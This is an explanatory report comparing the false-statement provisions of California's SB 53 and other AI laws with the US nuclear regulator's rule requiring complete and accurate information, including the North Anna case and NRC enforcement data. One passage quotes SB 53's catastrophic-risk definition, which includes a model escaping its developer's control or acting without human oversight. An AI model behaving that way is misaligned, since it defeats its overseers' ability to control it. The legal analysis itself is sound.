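# Bans on false and misleading safety statements in AI law, compared with the nuclear duty of complete and accurate information

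## What are these rules, and why compare AI law with nuclear law?

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union penalise AI developers for false or misleading statements about safety, or for giving wrong information to the authorities. American nuclear law has a related and stricter rule. A company licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants and materials, must ensure that what it tells the NRC is complete and accurate in every respect that matters.

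Both sets of rules address the same problem. A public authority that oversees a dangerous technology gets much of its knowledge from the companies it oversees, because they run the equipment, do the tests and keep the records. The NRC regulates more than 2,000 licences for radioactive materials and carries out 600 to 800 inspections of the licence holders a year, or roughly one per licence every three years. Power reactors get much closer attention, but the agency still relies largely on what the operator records and submits. The Commission gave this dependence as its reason for adopting the current accuracy rule in 1987. Chilk (1987) relayed its explanation to agency staff in *Staff Requirements*, writing that the NRC cannot meet its legal responsibilities unless companies are accurate and forthright with it.

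AI developers have a similar advantage over the governments that oversee them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, observes that the leading AI companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do and what could go wrong. It also cites an index that scored the main developers on public transparency in 2024. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures to reduce those risks.

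The same study describes how companies can mislead the public when they hold evidence that the public lacks. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research and paid for campaigns to cast doubt on them. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts uncertain. In both cases, the companies faced lawsuits over their statements decades later.

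### Three different duties

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it gives real help towards making a biological weapon in three out of ten attempts. The duty of honesty that the law imposes determines what the developer must do next.

A duty not to mislead the public prohibits the developer from announcing that its tests found no such danger. The duty applies only to statements, so a developer that publishes nothing has not broken it. The state AI laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), contain prohibitions of this kind.

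A duty to answer an agency's questions truthfully requires a developer to disclose information only when the agency asks for it. If the agency asks for the results of every weapons test, the developer must hand over the three bad attempts along with the seven harmless ones. The EU's AI Act works partly in this way, with fines for companies that send wrong or incomplete answers.

Under a duty to give complete and accurate information without being asked, the developer would have to report the three bad attempts because it could see for itself that they mattered. US nuclear law imposes such a duty. NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires a reactor company's submissions, and the records it must keep, to be complete and accurate "in all material respects". The company must also volunteer information that it has identified as significant for public safety.

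Real statutes mix these duties. SB 53 also requires developers to disclose some things unprompted (the full text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment of models in internal use, normally every three months. Any developer the Act covers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The developer in the example therefore probably could not stay silent in California. SB 53 lists what developers must disclose. Nuclear law has long lists too, but Chilk's papers explain that its duty to volunteer information exists to cover what the lists leave out.

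### Four legal terms

A statement is *material* if it could influence the person or agency that relies on it. In a report on a reactor site, signs of a geological fault under the site are material, but a misprinted page number is not. Each law has its own test, and the differences can decide a case.

That example comes from a real dispute in which the NRC took action in 1976 against the Virginia Electric and Power Company over what the company had told it about the geology of its North Anna plant. Some of the charges concerned false statements, and others concerned an *omission*, which means leaving out something the recipient needed. For instance, the company had not given the NRC reports by its own geology consultant. The Commission decided that a material omission counts as much as a material falsehood, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1978.

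The *fault standard* is the state of mind that a violation requires. If an employee accidentally copies the wrong test result into a safety report, the company has broken the law under strict liability. Under a negligence standard, it has broken the law only if a reasonably careful company would have caught the error. If the law requires knowledge or intent, the company has not broken it. In the North Anna case, the NRC held that a company can be liable without knowing that its statement is false. California's SB 53 is more lenient. Its good-faith exception exempts a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

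A *civil penalty* is money that a company pays to the government for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. Under California's SB 53, for example, the Attorney General can sue a large AI developer for up to $1 million over a false safety statement. The NRC imposes civil penalties too, but it can also take away a company's licence, which no court can order under SB 53.

### The companies under these rules

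In nuclear law the regulated company is the *licensee*, which holds an NRC licence, for example to run a reactor. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. nuclear industry*, the country had 94 commercial reactors at 54 plants in March 2026. Holders of materials licences are far more numerous and often much smaller, and the NRC has handed supervision of over 15,000 further licences to state governments. In *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, the NRC's chairman, Wright, voted to approve a draft enforcement policy that holds licensees responsible for the acts of employees, contractors and suppliers.

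By comparison, the AI laws cover a handful of companies. Under the state laws, a *frontier developer* is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53 counts operations from later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and it covers a company as soon as training starts. A *large* frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the detailed obligations apply to large developers. The EU uses the term *general-purpose AI provider* for a company that places a broadly capable model on the European market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers.

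The scope of the California prohibition depends partly on the definition of a *frontier AI framework*, the published document in which a large developer sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including the capability levels that would count as dangerous, protection against theft of the model, the use of outside assessors and the response to safety incidents. The developer decides what to promise on each topic and must then keep its promises. A nuclear licensee mostly reports on its compliance with requirements that the NRC wrote or approved, whereas a developer in California reports on its compliance with its own document, so a company that promises little has fewer commitments to break or misreport.

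*Catastrophic risk* has a narrow meaning. Under SB 53 it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
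- escape the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition of catastrophic risk also does not cover the harms described in most news stories about chatbots. A developer that lied about its product's effect on one vulnerable user might break other laws, but it would not be making a false statement about catastrophic risk.

### The laws and their dates

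The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois statutes together as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. With the EU and nuclear rules added, the order in which they take effect is:

- **The NRC's completeness and accuracy rule** (10 CFR 50.9 and its sister provisions): published on 31 December 1987 and in force since early 1988. The NRC's newer Part 53, a separate set of reactor licensing rules, repeats it almost word for word in eCFR's *§ 53.070 Completeness and accuracy of information*.
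- **The EU AI Act**: duties for general-purpose AI providers since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine them since 2 August 2026.
- **SB 53** (California): signed on 29 September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, the date in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).
- **The RAISE Act** (New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act): amended in March 2026, in force from 1 January 2027.
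- **The Illinois Act** (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315): signed in July 2026, in force from 1 January 2027.

In early December 2026, then, California's is the only one of the three state prohibitions that a company can already break.

### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 relies on developers' own statements because of how it came about. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, and then convened experts to propose a policy for the most powerful models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That group produced the study by Bommasani and colleagues, who called their approach "trust but verify". They argued that the state should have developers publish what they know, because developers understand their technology best. But they also wanted independent checks on developers' claims, because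 tobacco and oil companies had misled the public despite their expertise.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put the law into practice, explains that the state trusts companies to design and carry out their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their precautions work.

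The statute develops the first half of that bargain much more than the second. SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit by an independent assessor, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the audit among the provisions that lawmakers dropped. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but it does not require the developer to hire any. Whistleblower protections and incident reporting give the state some other ways to learn the truth, though Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

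The prohibition on false statements is more important than its few lines in the Act suggest, because nobody has to check a developer's safety claim before the public reads it. The main safeguard against a false claim is the chance that someone later discovers it is false and the Attorney General sues.

### Earlier comparisons

The California study draws lessons from other industries, but not from nuclear power. Its main cases are the early internet, tobacco and fossil fuels, with shorter passages on pesticides, building codes and seat belts. For accident reporting, it uses aviation, vaccines, vehicles and cybersecurity. Some readers of the draft objected that AI companies publish far more about their risks than tobacco or oil companies ever did, and others suggested further cases. Bommasani and colleagues kept their cases but cautioned that they did not mean to attribute the same motives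 to AI companies. Nuclear comparisons are common elsewhere in writing about AI, but they usually concern arms control, international inspection or licensing. No published work appears to compare the false-statement provisions of the AI laws with the NRC's completeness and accuracy rule, so the comparison here is original and has no body of expert opinion to support it.

The main reason to compare AI law with nuclear law is that nuclear law is older. The NRC has been deciding since 1976 what counts as material, when silence is a violation and how to treat an honest mistake. The oldest state AI prohibition has been in force for eleven months, and the same questions will come up under it.

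The two settings also differ in ways that limit what AI law can learn from nuclear law. A nuclear company needs the government's permission to operate and deals with its regulator all the time. A developer in California needs no licence to train or release a model, and the statements that SB 53 prohibits are often made to the public. A rule that works on a company that could lose its licence to run a plant may work less well on one that risks a fine of at most $1 million per violation.

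## What does the nuclear accuracy rule require?

The main version of the rule, 10 CFR 50.9, covers nuclear power reactors. Its text, in NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), has two short paragraphs.

Paragraph (a) requires information to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". This applies to information that a licensee or licence applicant provides to the Commission, and to information that the company must maintain under a statute, regulation, Commission order or licence condition.

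Paragraph (b) requires companies to report some information without being asked. A company that has identified information as significant for public safety, or for national defence and security, must notify the administrator of the relevant NRC regional office within two working days. The duty does not apply where another rule already requires a report. A company violates the paragraph only if it fails to report information that it has identified as significant.

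Suppose a utility tests a backup diesel generator 20 times in a year and the generator fails to start twice. The utility violates paragraph (a) if it tells the NRC that all 20 tests succeeded, if it describes only the 18 successes, or if the failures are missing from a test log that its licence requires it to keep. Paragraph (b) applies if the utility's engineers recognise some other serious danger that no specific reporting rule covers.

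### Who must comply

Section 50.9 applies to applicants as well as licensees, so a company must give the NRC accurate information even before it has permission to build anything. In 1987 the NRC put the same two paragraphs into eight other parts of its regulations, covering matters such as radioactive materials, waste disposal, transport and exports. eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), the version for users of radioactive materials, still had the same wording in July 2026.

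Some related provisions cover different people. NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1999), which covers spent fuel storage, also binds companies that hold an NRC certificate but no licence. NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), which covers the individuals who operate reactor controls, contains the accuracy standard but no duty to volunteer information. The Commission had proposed such a duty for operators but dropped it after public comment.

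Section 50.9 does not bind suppliers that are neither applicants nor licensees. Such a supplier, for example a reactor vendor, can still ask the NRC to approve a "topical report", a document on one safety subject that several plants can then use in their own licensing. According to a 2019 NRC notice, a petitioner named Lieberman asked the agency to hold vendors and contractors who seek its approvals to the same legal standard as licensees. The NRC published an amended version of the petition for comment in January 2014, received one further comment, in support, and dropped the idea in 2019. Lieberman complained to the trade newsletter RadWaste Monitor that people who submit such reports now have "a moral but no legal incentive" to get them right, because the NRC can act only against deliberate errors.

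A separate provision, the deliberate misconduct rule (10 CFR 50.5), prohibits licensees, their employees and their contractors from submitting information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. Honest or careless mistakes do not violate this rule.

### What counts as complete and accurate

Paragraph (a) covers anything the company gives the NRC, whether in a licence application, a letter or a conversation with an inspector. The enforcement policy that the Commission approved with the rule made allowances for speech, because people who answer aloud have little time to reflect and no manager to check their words. An unsworn oral error would normally bring no enforcement action unless it involved at least careless disregard for the truth, or a company official had given wrong information about something significant. "Official" included everyone from first-line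 supervisors upwards. The company could lose this protection if it received a transcript or meeting summary containing the error and did not correct it promptly.

The same policy gave companies a reason to correct their own mistakes. The NRC would generally take no action if a licensee promptly found and corrected an error before the agency relied on it or asked about it.

The standard also covers records that never leave the plant. One commenter on the draft rule predicted a "compliance nightmare" if the NRC required every internal file to be complete, because companies check only a small share of their documents as closely as their submissions. The Commission replied that its record-keeping requirements had always implied that records must be accurate, and that an incomplete quality assurance file was already a violation. It added that the rule does not require companies to keep any additional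 records. An engineer's private notes therefore fall outside paragraph (a) unless an NRC requirement covers them or the company gives them to the agency.

Information is "complete" under the rule if it omits nothing material. NRC reviewers routinely ask applicants for clarification, and the Commission explained that such a request does not by itself show that the applicant left out something it should have included.

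The rule does not define "material". Under the North Anna decision of 1976, information is material if it has a natural tendency or capability to influence an agency decision-maker. The Commission also put the test more practically, as whether a reasonable member of the NRC's staff should consider the information in doing the job. In the generator example, two failures in 20 tests are plainly material, since a reviewer judging whether the plant has reliable backup power should consider them. The utility could not defend itself by showing that the reviewer would have approved the plant anyway.

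Paragraph (a) imposes strict liability, so the company's state of mind affects how severely the NRC treats a violation, but not whether there was one.

### Information the company must volunteer

Paragraph (b) attracted more opposition than the rest of the rule. Many of the 23 organisations and individuals that commented wanted the Commission to drop the paragraph. Some objected that "significant" was undefined and that nervous licensees would send it too many trivial reports.

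The Commission answered that the duty depends on whether the licensee itself recognizes that information is significant. Companies do not have to guess what the NRC would consider material, which the Commission conceded was "an arguably vague standard". A company therefore does not breach paragraph (b) by failing to identify a danger. If it receives an alarming test result and honestly fails to see its importance, the paragraph does not require it to report the result.

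The rule could reward a company for not thinking carefully about bad news. The Commission partly addressed this by saying that the NRC can use objective evidence to decide whether a company recognised the significance of what it knew. An internal memo that treats a finding as urgent would presumably count as such evidence, whatever the company's managers said later.

Failing to look can also violate other rules. Part 21 of the NRC's regulations requires companies to report certain safety defects, and under the 1987 enforcement policy, a company committed a violation if an inadequate review caused it to miss such a report. Separate rules on reactor events, 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73, require reports whether or not the company thinks the event is important. Paragraph (b) covers only information that the specific rules leave out, so its lenient test applies to fairly little.

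The rule also treats a partial account differently from silence. If the utility in the example sends the NRC a report on its generators, paragraph (a) requires the report to be complete in all material respects, even if nobody at the utility recognised that the missing test results mattered. The utility's recognition is decisive only for information that is in neither its submissions nor its required records.

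### Section 186 and the North Anna case

Before 1987 the NRC had no general accuracy rule of this kind. It relied mainly on section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allows it to revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in an application or in a statement of fact it has demanded under section 182. Section 234 allows it to impose civil penalties. Neither section specifies whether silence can be a false statement, or whether a company can violate the law by making a false statement that it believes is true.

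Both questions came up in the North Anna dispute. Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) had applied for licences to build four reactors in rural Louisa County, Virginia. *VEPCO at Fault* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975) reports that an NRC licensing board found the company responsible for 12 material false statements, made between 1968 and 1973 at various stages of its application. The board fined the company $60,000 and ordered it to take certain actions. According to the article, these were the most severe penalties in the board's 13-year history.

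The statements concerned geological faulting at the site. A fault is a fracture along which rock has moved, and further movement could damage a reactor. Some of VEPCO's written statements about faulting were false. Besides withholding its consultant's reports, the company had twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at the hearings on its construction permits.

VEPCO had a sympathetic defence, because all the parties accepted that it had believed its statements when it made them, and nobody alleged that it meant to deceive the agency. In a separate proceeding, an NRC appeal board also found that the site was stable despite the geological fault and that the company could build and operate the plant there without undue risk. A federal court upheld that finding in 1976.

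The Commission nonetheless ruled against VEPCO. It read section 186 to cover honest mistakes as well as silence on "issues of major importance to licensing decisions", because it needs true and full information to do its job. An agency deciding whether a site is safe has the same problem whether the applicant lied about a fault, made a mistake about it or never mentioned it.

The Commission found seven material false statements, cleared VEPCO on 12 other charges and set the civil penalty at $32,500, less than the licensing board had imposed. VEPCO and a local group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, challenged the order in court. VEPCO argued that the Commission had misread section 186. The Coalition thought the penalty far too mild and objected to the acquittals.

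The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both challenges in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). It called the Commission's reading of section 186 "stringent" but found it consistent with the history of the Act and with the agency's duty to protect public health and safety. VEPCO's lack of intent to deceive did matter to the penalty, and the court cited it when holding that $32,500 was not unreasonably low.

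The court also dealt with expert opinion, which is harder to classify as true or false. Two of the charges the Commission dismissed concerned an opinion that VEPCO's consultant sincerely held and had based on investigations that were neither inadequate nor negligent. The Coalition feared that companies could now escape liability by presenting their claims as expert views. The court disagreed, because nothing in the case suggested that the Commission would excuse an opinion the expert did not really hold, or a false statement of fact disguised as an opinion.

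The Coalition tried again in November 1978, when it asked the NRC to revoke the operating licences for North Anna over alleged material false statements. The NRC refused in June 1979.

### Why the NRC wrote a new rule in 1987

The North Anna decision gave the NRC broad powers, but it also meant that a company was guilty of a "material false statement" whether it had lied or made an innocent error. The Commission acknowledged in 1987 that most people understand that charge as an accusation of lying. It worried that companies might hold back information for fear of the label, which would defeat the purpose of the policy.

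A few commenters wanted to keep the label for a broad range of errors. They argued that its stigma gave companies a stronger incentive to report fully and on time. But the Commission thought it would get more accurate information by reserving the label for the worst cases, and most commenters supported the change.

The rule therefore separates the violation from the accusation. Inaccurate or incomplete information violates section 50.9, and the NRC can respond with its full range of sanctions without calling the error a material false statement. The Commission said that it expected to use the old label rarely, and in two situations:

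- a company makes a written or sworn statement that it knows to be inaccurate or incomplete, or makes one with careless disregard for whether it is;
- someone makes an unsworn oral statement and the NRC can clearly demonstrate that the speaker knew it was inaccurate or incomplete.

"Careless disregard" is more serious than ordinary negligence, though one commenter objected that the phrase suggested the latter. Commissioner Carr proposed explaining it as recklessness, or callous indifference to one's responsibilities or to the consequences of one's actions. For example, an engineer who copies a figure wrongly is negligent, but one who signs a safety report without caring whether the figures are real shows careless disregard.

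The NRC deliberately left "material false statement" undefined. The Department of Justice supported this because a civil definition could have confused criminal cases. The general federal false-statements statute, 18 USC 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency or to conceal a material fact from it by a trick or scheme. Prosecutors can bring charges under that statute whatever label the NRC chooses and whatever action it takes.

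The new rule also gave the NRC a firmer legal basis for requiring accuracy. One commenter argued that section 186 covers only false statements in applications and in answers to formal demands under section 182, so the agency had no authority over other statements. The Commission admitted that one could read the section that way, but replied that the court in the North Anna case had accepted a wider reading. It added that the new rule did not depend on section 186 alone, because other parts of the Act let the NRC make regulations and set licensing requirements. Section 186 also lets the agency revoke a licence for violating any of its regulations, which now included one requiring accuracy.

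The Commission said that the rule created no new obligations. That is fair for paragraph (a), which keeps the North Anna standard, but paragraph (b) arguably weakens the earlier duty. In 1976 the Commission had insisted that companies must pass on anything material to a licensing decision, even if it comes from an unexpected source, and that a company could be liable without intending to hide anything. Since 1987, a company that does not report information outside its submissions, its required records and the specific reporting rules is liable only if it recognised that information's importance. The Commission described paragraph (b) as codifying the earlier duty "in modified form".

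### Has Executive Order 14300 changed the rule?

The NRC is now rewriting most of its regulations, but it does not appear to have changed the accuracy rule or proposed changing it. In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the agency to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its rules. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives the deadline as 23 November 2026, but the work will run past that date. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which lists the planned rules as of 1 September, shows more than a dozen final rules due between January and March 2027. None of the listed titles refers to completeness and accuracy.

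A change to the accuracy rule, section 50.9, would most likely appear in one of the two broadest proposals for reactors. The first, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026), would amend much of Part 50, which includes section 50.9. Its summary of major provisions covers construction, siting, emergency planning and quality assurance, among other subjects, but lists no change to section 50.9. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists ten changes in the second proposal, from September, and the accuracy rule is not among them. Summaries can omit small amendments, so a minor change remains possible until the NRC publishes the final texts, which it plans to do in February and March 2027.

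The agency has already finished one important reactor rule under the order. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants for commercial licences will be able to rely on test data from demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War. They must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and their project that could affect safety. An applicant that left out such a difference would probably also violate section 50.9(a), because its application would be incomplete in a material respect.

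The rewriting could still change what the accuracy rule covers in practice. The September proposal would reduce routine reporting and record-keeping and revise the rules on reporting defects and non-emergency events. Paragraph (a) covers internal records only if the NRC or a statute requires them, so it would apply to fewer records. Paragraph (b) covers information that the specific reporting rules leave out, so it would apply to more information. But some information that companies must now report in every case would then reach the NRC only if the company recognised its significance.

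The July proposal would also let licensees change some of their safety analysis methods without the NRC review now required, provided they follow an approved programme for checking their models. The NRC would see less of this work in advance and rely more on the licensees' own records.

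## What has the NRC done when it was given false or incomplete information?

In recent years the NRC has usually responded to false or incomplete information with a written notice or a settlement in which the company promises improvements. Fines have been rare. In a few older and more serious cases, federal prosecutors also took action, and the companies paid much larger sums.

The accuracy rule covers honest mistakes as well as lies, so a violation alone reveals little about how badly a company behaved. The NRC judges the company's conduct when it decides how severe the violation was.

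### How the NRC grades a violation

The NRC grades violations under its Enforcement Policy, a policy statement that it can depart from when a case calls for it (NRC, 2025). The policy has four severity levels. Level I is for violations with serious actual or possible consequences, and Level IV is for those that are more than minor but have little or no potential effect on safety. Violations at Levels I to III count as "escalated" and can lead to a fine.

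The NRC handles most violations at operating reactors under a separate system, in which it rates a problem by its risk to safety and normally imposes no fine. It puts false information violations on the severity scale even when they happen at a reactor, because false information can keep the agency from learning of a problem and acting on it. A wrong entry in a test log can do this even if it does not make the reactor any more dangerous.

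The level depends mainly on what the NRC would probably have done if it had known the truth, and on whether a company official lied or showed careless disregard for accuracy. The table below gives the policy's examples.

| With the truth, the NRC would probably have... | Ordinary error | Lie or careless disregard by a company official |
|---|---|---|
| ordered the company to stop work, or taken other immediate action | Level II | Level I |
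| reconsidered a regulatory position, or made a substantial further inquiry | Level III | Level II |

Suppose again that a utility reports that a backup generator passed 20 tests when it failed two of them. If the truth would have led the NRC to make a substantial further inquiry, a clerical slip is a Level III violation and a manager's lie is Level II. If the failures were so bad that the NRC would have shut the reactor down, the slip is Level II and the lie is Level I.

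An innocent mistake about something vital can therefore be rated as severe as a lie about something less important. This gives companies a reason to take the most care in checking the facts that matter most to safety. The examples also treat careless disregard as severely as a deliberate lie, so a manager gains no protection by signing a report without looking at it.

The same scale applies to companies that withhold information or fail to make a required report. The NRC normally cites a company for not reporting an event only if the company knew about the event, but not realising that it had to be reported is no excuse. Failing to make a report is a Level IV violation, the lowest on the scale, if the report would only have led the NRC to widen its next routine inspection.

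When the NRC sets a violation's severity level, it considers how it would likely have responded to accurate information. This softens the effect of the rule's broad definition of "material". A utility is still liable if it shows that the reviewer would have approved the plant anyway, but the violation may get a lower severity level.

The weakness of this approach is that the NRC has to judge what it would have decided with complete and accurate information, often after it knows how events turned out. An agency embarrassed by an accident may be too ready to believe that it would have acted on the truth. The test is more mechanical for the performance figures that reactor companies send the NRC, which it rates green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. Wrong data that hid a change from green to white is a Level IV violation, and wrong data that hid a change from green to yellow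 or red is Level III.

The NRC normally considers any wilful violation for Level III or above. A deliberate lie by a junior employee is not automatically a Level I or II violation, because the examples for those levels mostly concern officials. When choosing the level, the NRC looks at the person's rank and training, what the lie concealed and whether anyone gained from it.

### Credit for correcting an error

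The current policy keeps the 1987 allowance for errors that a company promptly corrects. But once the NRC has relied on or questioned the information, it normally takes some action even if the company then corrects the error. A company cannot know when a reviewer will open its file, so it has good reason to recheck a submission soon after sending it.

Under the policy, the NRC normally does not cite a company for a statement that was accurate when made but that new evidence later proves wrong, as long as the company corrects it when the evidence arrives.

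The NRC does not normally treat failure to correct an error as a second violation unless the company recognises that the information is significant. But it may treat the original error more severely if the company found it and did not report it, or missed clear chances to find it. In serious cases that cast doubt on a company's trustworthiness, the NRC can also modify, suspend or revoke its licence.

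### How the NRC sets a fine

The starting point for a fine depends on the type of licensee as well as the severity level. The NRC mainly considers how dangerous the company's materials are, and then its ability to pay. These were the base penalties for three types of licensee in August 2025:

| Licensee | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | $360,000 | $288,000 | $180,000 |
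| Industrial radiographer or other large materials user | $36,000 | $28,800 | $18,000 |
| Hospital, university or other small user | $18,000 | $14,400 | $9,000 |

The NRC then adjusts the amount for the company's conduct. If the violation is Level III, was not wilful, and is the company's first escalated violation in about two years, the NRC considers only how well the company corrected it. The company pays nothing if it fixes the problem promptly and thoroughly, and otherwise pays the base penalty.

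For more serious, wilful or repeated violations, the NRC also considers whether the company deserves credit for finding the problem. The company normally pays nothing if it gets credit for both finding and fixing it. It pays the base penalty if it gets credit for only one, and double the base penalty if it gets credit for neither.

Suppose a reactor manager deliberately falsifies a report, the NRC classes the violation as Level II, and the company responds well once the lie is discovered. The ordinary calculation gives a fine of zero if the company discovered the lie itself, and $288,000 if an NRC inspector discovered it and the company should have caught it. The NRC can depart from either result, but the formula gives companies a strong incentive to investigate their own staff.

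The law also caps each fine. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026) lists the maximum as $372,240 per violation per day, unchanged from the year before. A doubled Level I penalty for a reactor would be $720,000, so the cap removes almost all of the increase.

To impose a large fine, the NRC has to cite several violations or fine the company for several days of one. It can fine by the day if the company knew about a violation of Level III or above and had a clear opportunity to correct it but didn't. At the maximum rate, the fine for 30 days would be about $11.2 million.

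The NRC has revised the policy since August 2025, and the new version took effect on 27 February 2026. The NRC's notice of the revision (2026) lists changes to the severity examples for several other activities but none for inaccurate information. Penalty amounts may have changed, however. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear companies, reports in *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) that the Commission also approved new flexibility to adjust certain base penalties.

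### How often the NRC takes action

The NRC's *Office of Enforcement Annual Reports* go back to fiscal year 1998, and the latest two cover 2024 and 2025. The first column below comes from the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2024*. The second comes from a summary of the 2025 report in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). The figures cover all kinds of violations, from lost radioactive sources to badly maintained pumps.

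| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated enforcement actions | 73 | 71 |
| Notices without a fine | 54 | 56 |
| Notices with a proposed fine | 14 | 12 |
| Total of proposed fines | $188,000 | $203,400 |
| Proposed fines against reactor companies | none | none |

The NRC proposed 14 fines in 2024, averaging about $13,400, and 12 in 2025, averaging about $17,000. Only one of the 2024 fines and two of the 2025 fines involved wilful conduct. Yearly totals were higher earlier in the decade, when the NRC proposed several fines against reactor companies, and they averaged $311,400 from 2021 to 2025.

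The 2024 report does not count violations of the accuracy rule separately, but a rough count is possible from its case lists. None of the 2024 fines cites the rule or one of its sister provisions. The fines in the public list add up to the full $188,000, so the list appears complete. Of the published notices that were sent to licensees without a fine, one cites the rule, and it went to the operator of the Edwin I. Hatch plant in Georgia.

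The published record for 2024 contains one escalated citation of a company under the accuracy rule and no fines. The true number of citations may be higher because the public lists omit security cases.

The pattern was similar at reactors in 2025. The NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions* describes seven cases. None of the descriptions mentions the accuracy rule, although one case probably involved a false document.

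In 2024 the NRC recorded an average of roughly five to eleven lower-level, or "non-escalated", violations per reactor, depending on the region. Some may have concerned inaccurate records or late reports, but the annual report does not divide them by subject.

A company can also contest a proposed fine. In 2024 the NRC issued one order imposing a $17,500 fine it had proposed earlier, in a case unrelated to the accuracy rule. Companies disputed five lesser violations that year, and the NRC withdrew none. It issued four other orders, none of which suspended or revoked a licence.

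A notice without a fine is fair evidence that the company fixed the problem, but weak evidence that it looked for it. Under the NRC's formula, a company with a clean recent record pays nothing for a Level III violation that was not wilful if it corrects the problem well, even if an NRC inspector found it. The NRC regards a high share of notices without fines as a good result that shows most companies find and correct violations themselves, but its formula does not support that conclusion.

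### False records of routine checks

In the Hatch case, a senior radiation protection technician falsified some of the nuclear plant's survey records. In these surveys, technicians measure radiation and contamination in different areas of the plant so that the company can decide what precautions its workers need.

On 27 August 2024 the NRC cited Southern Nuclear, the plant's operator, for two related violations. The company had failed to keep survey records that were complete and accurate in all material respects, and to make reasonable surveys of the areas concerned. The NRC graded the two as a single Level III problem and did not propose a fine.

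Southern Nuclear was responsible for the technician's falsification, although the false records were internal. At 2025 rates, the base penalty for a Level III violation at a reactor was $180,000. If the NRC treated the violation as wilful, the lack of a fine would normally mean that the company got credit for both finding and fixing the problem.

A similar case arose at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. Entergy, the plant's operator, required staff to tour set areas and check conditions there. Many times they did not visit every area, so the plant's required records were not complete and accurate. After an investigation uncovered the missed tours, the NRC cited Entergy in April 2019 for a Level III problem that included a violation of the accuracy rule.

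In both cases, the underlying failure was that someone skipped dull, repetitive work. A missed tour causes no visible damage if nothing is wrong that day, and a false record then removes the only sign that anyone missed it. The cases suggest that a company can send its regulator sincere assurances based on records that its own employees made up. They give no reason to think that senior managers set out to deceive the NRC.

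The same problem occurs at small licensees. In March 2025 the NRC cited a former radiation safety officer at Hartford Hospital for deliberate misconduct. According to the NRC's *2025 Individual Actions*, the officer had prepared and submitted a contamination spill report that contained inaccurate survey results.

### Cases that ended in mediation

In some cases of deliberate falsification, the NRC does not formally cite the company. Mistras Group supplied services to the nuclear industry but was not an NRC licensee. Two of its employees falsified calibration certificates for equipment used in nondestructive testing at nuclear plants, which examines a part without damaging it, for example with sound waves. A calibration certificate is the evidence that an instrument measures correctly, so a false one casts doubt on every later test that relied on the instrument.

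The two employees were convicted of crimes and banned from NRC-licensed work, one for two years and the other for five. Mistras went to mediation with the NRC in March 2024. In May the agency issued a *confirmatory order*, which makes a company's settlement promises legally binding. In return for those promises, the NRC agreed not to cite or fine Mistras for the apparent violation.

In July 2025, after two days of mediation, the NRC issued a confirmatory order to the Quad Cities plant in Illinois over six apparent violations connected with a valve on a reactor pressure vessel that was in the wrong position. The company agreed to wide-ranging corrective actions, and the NRC did not cite it for any of the apparent violations or propose a fine.

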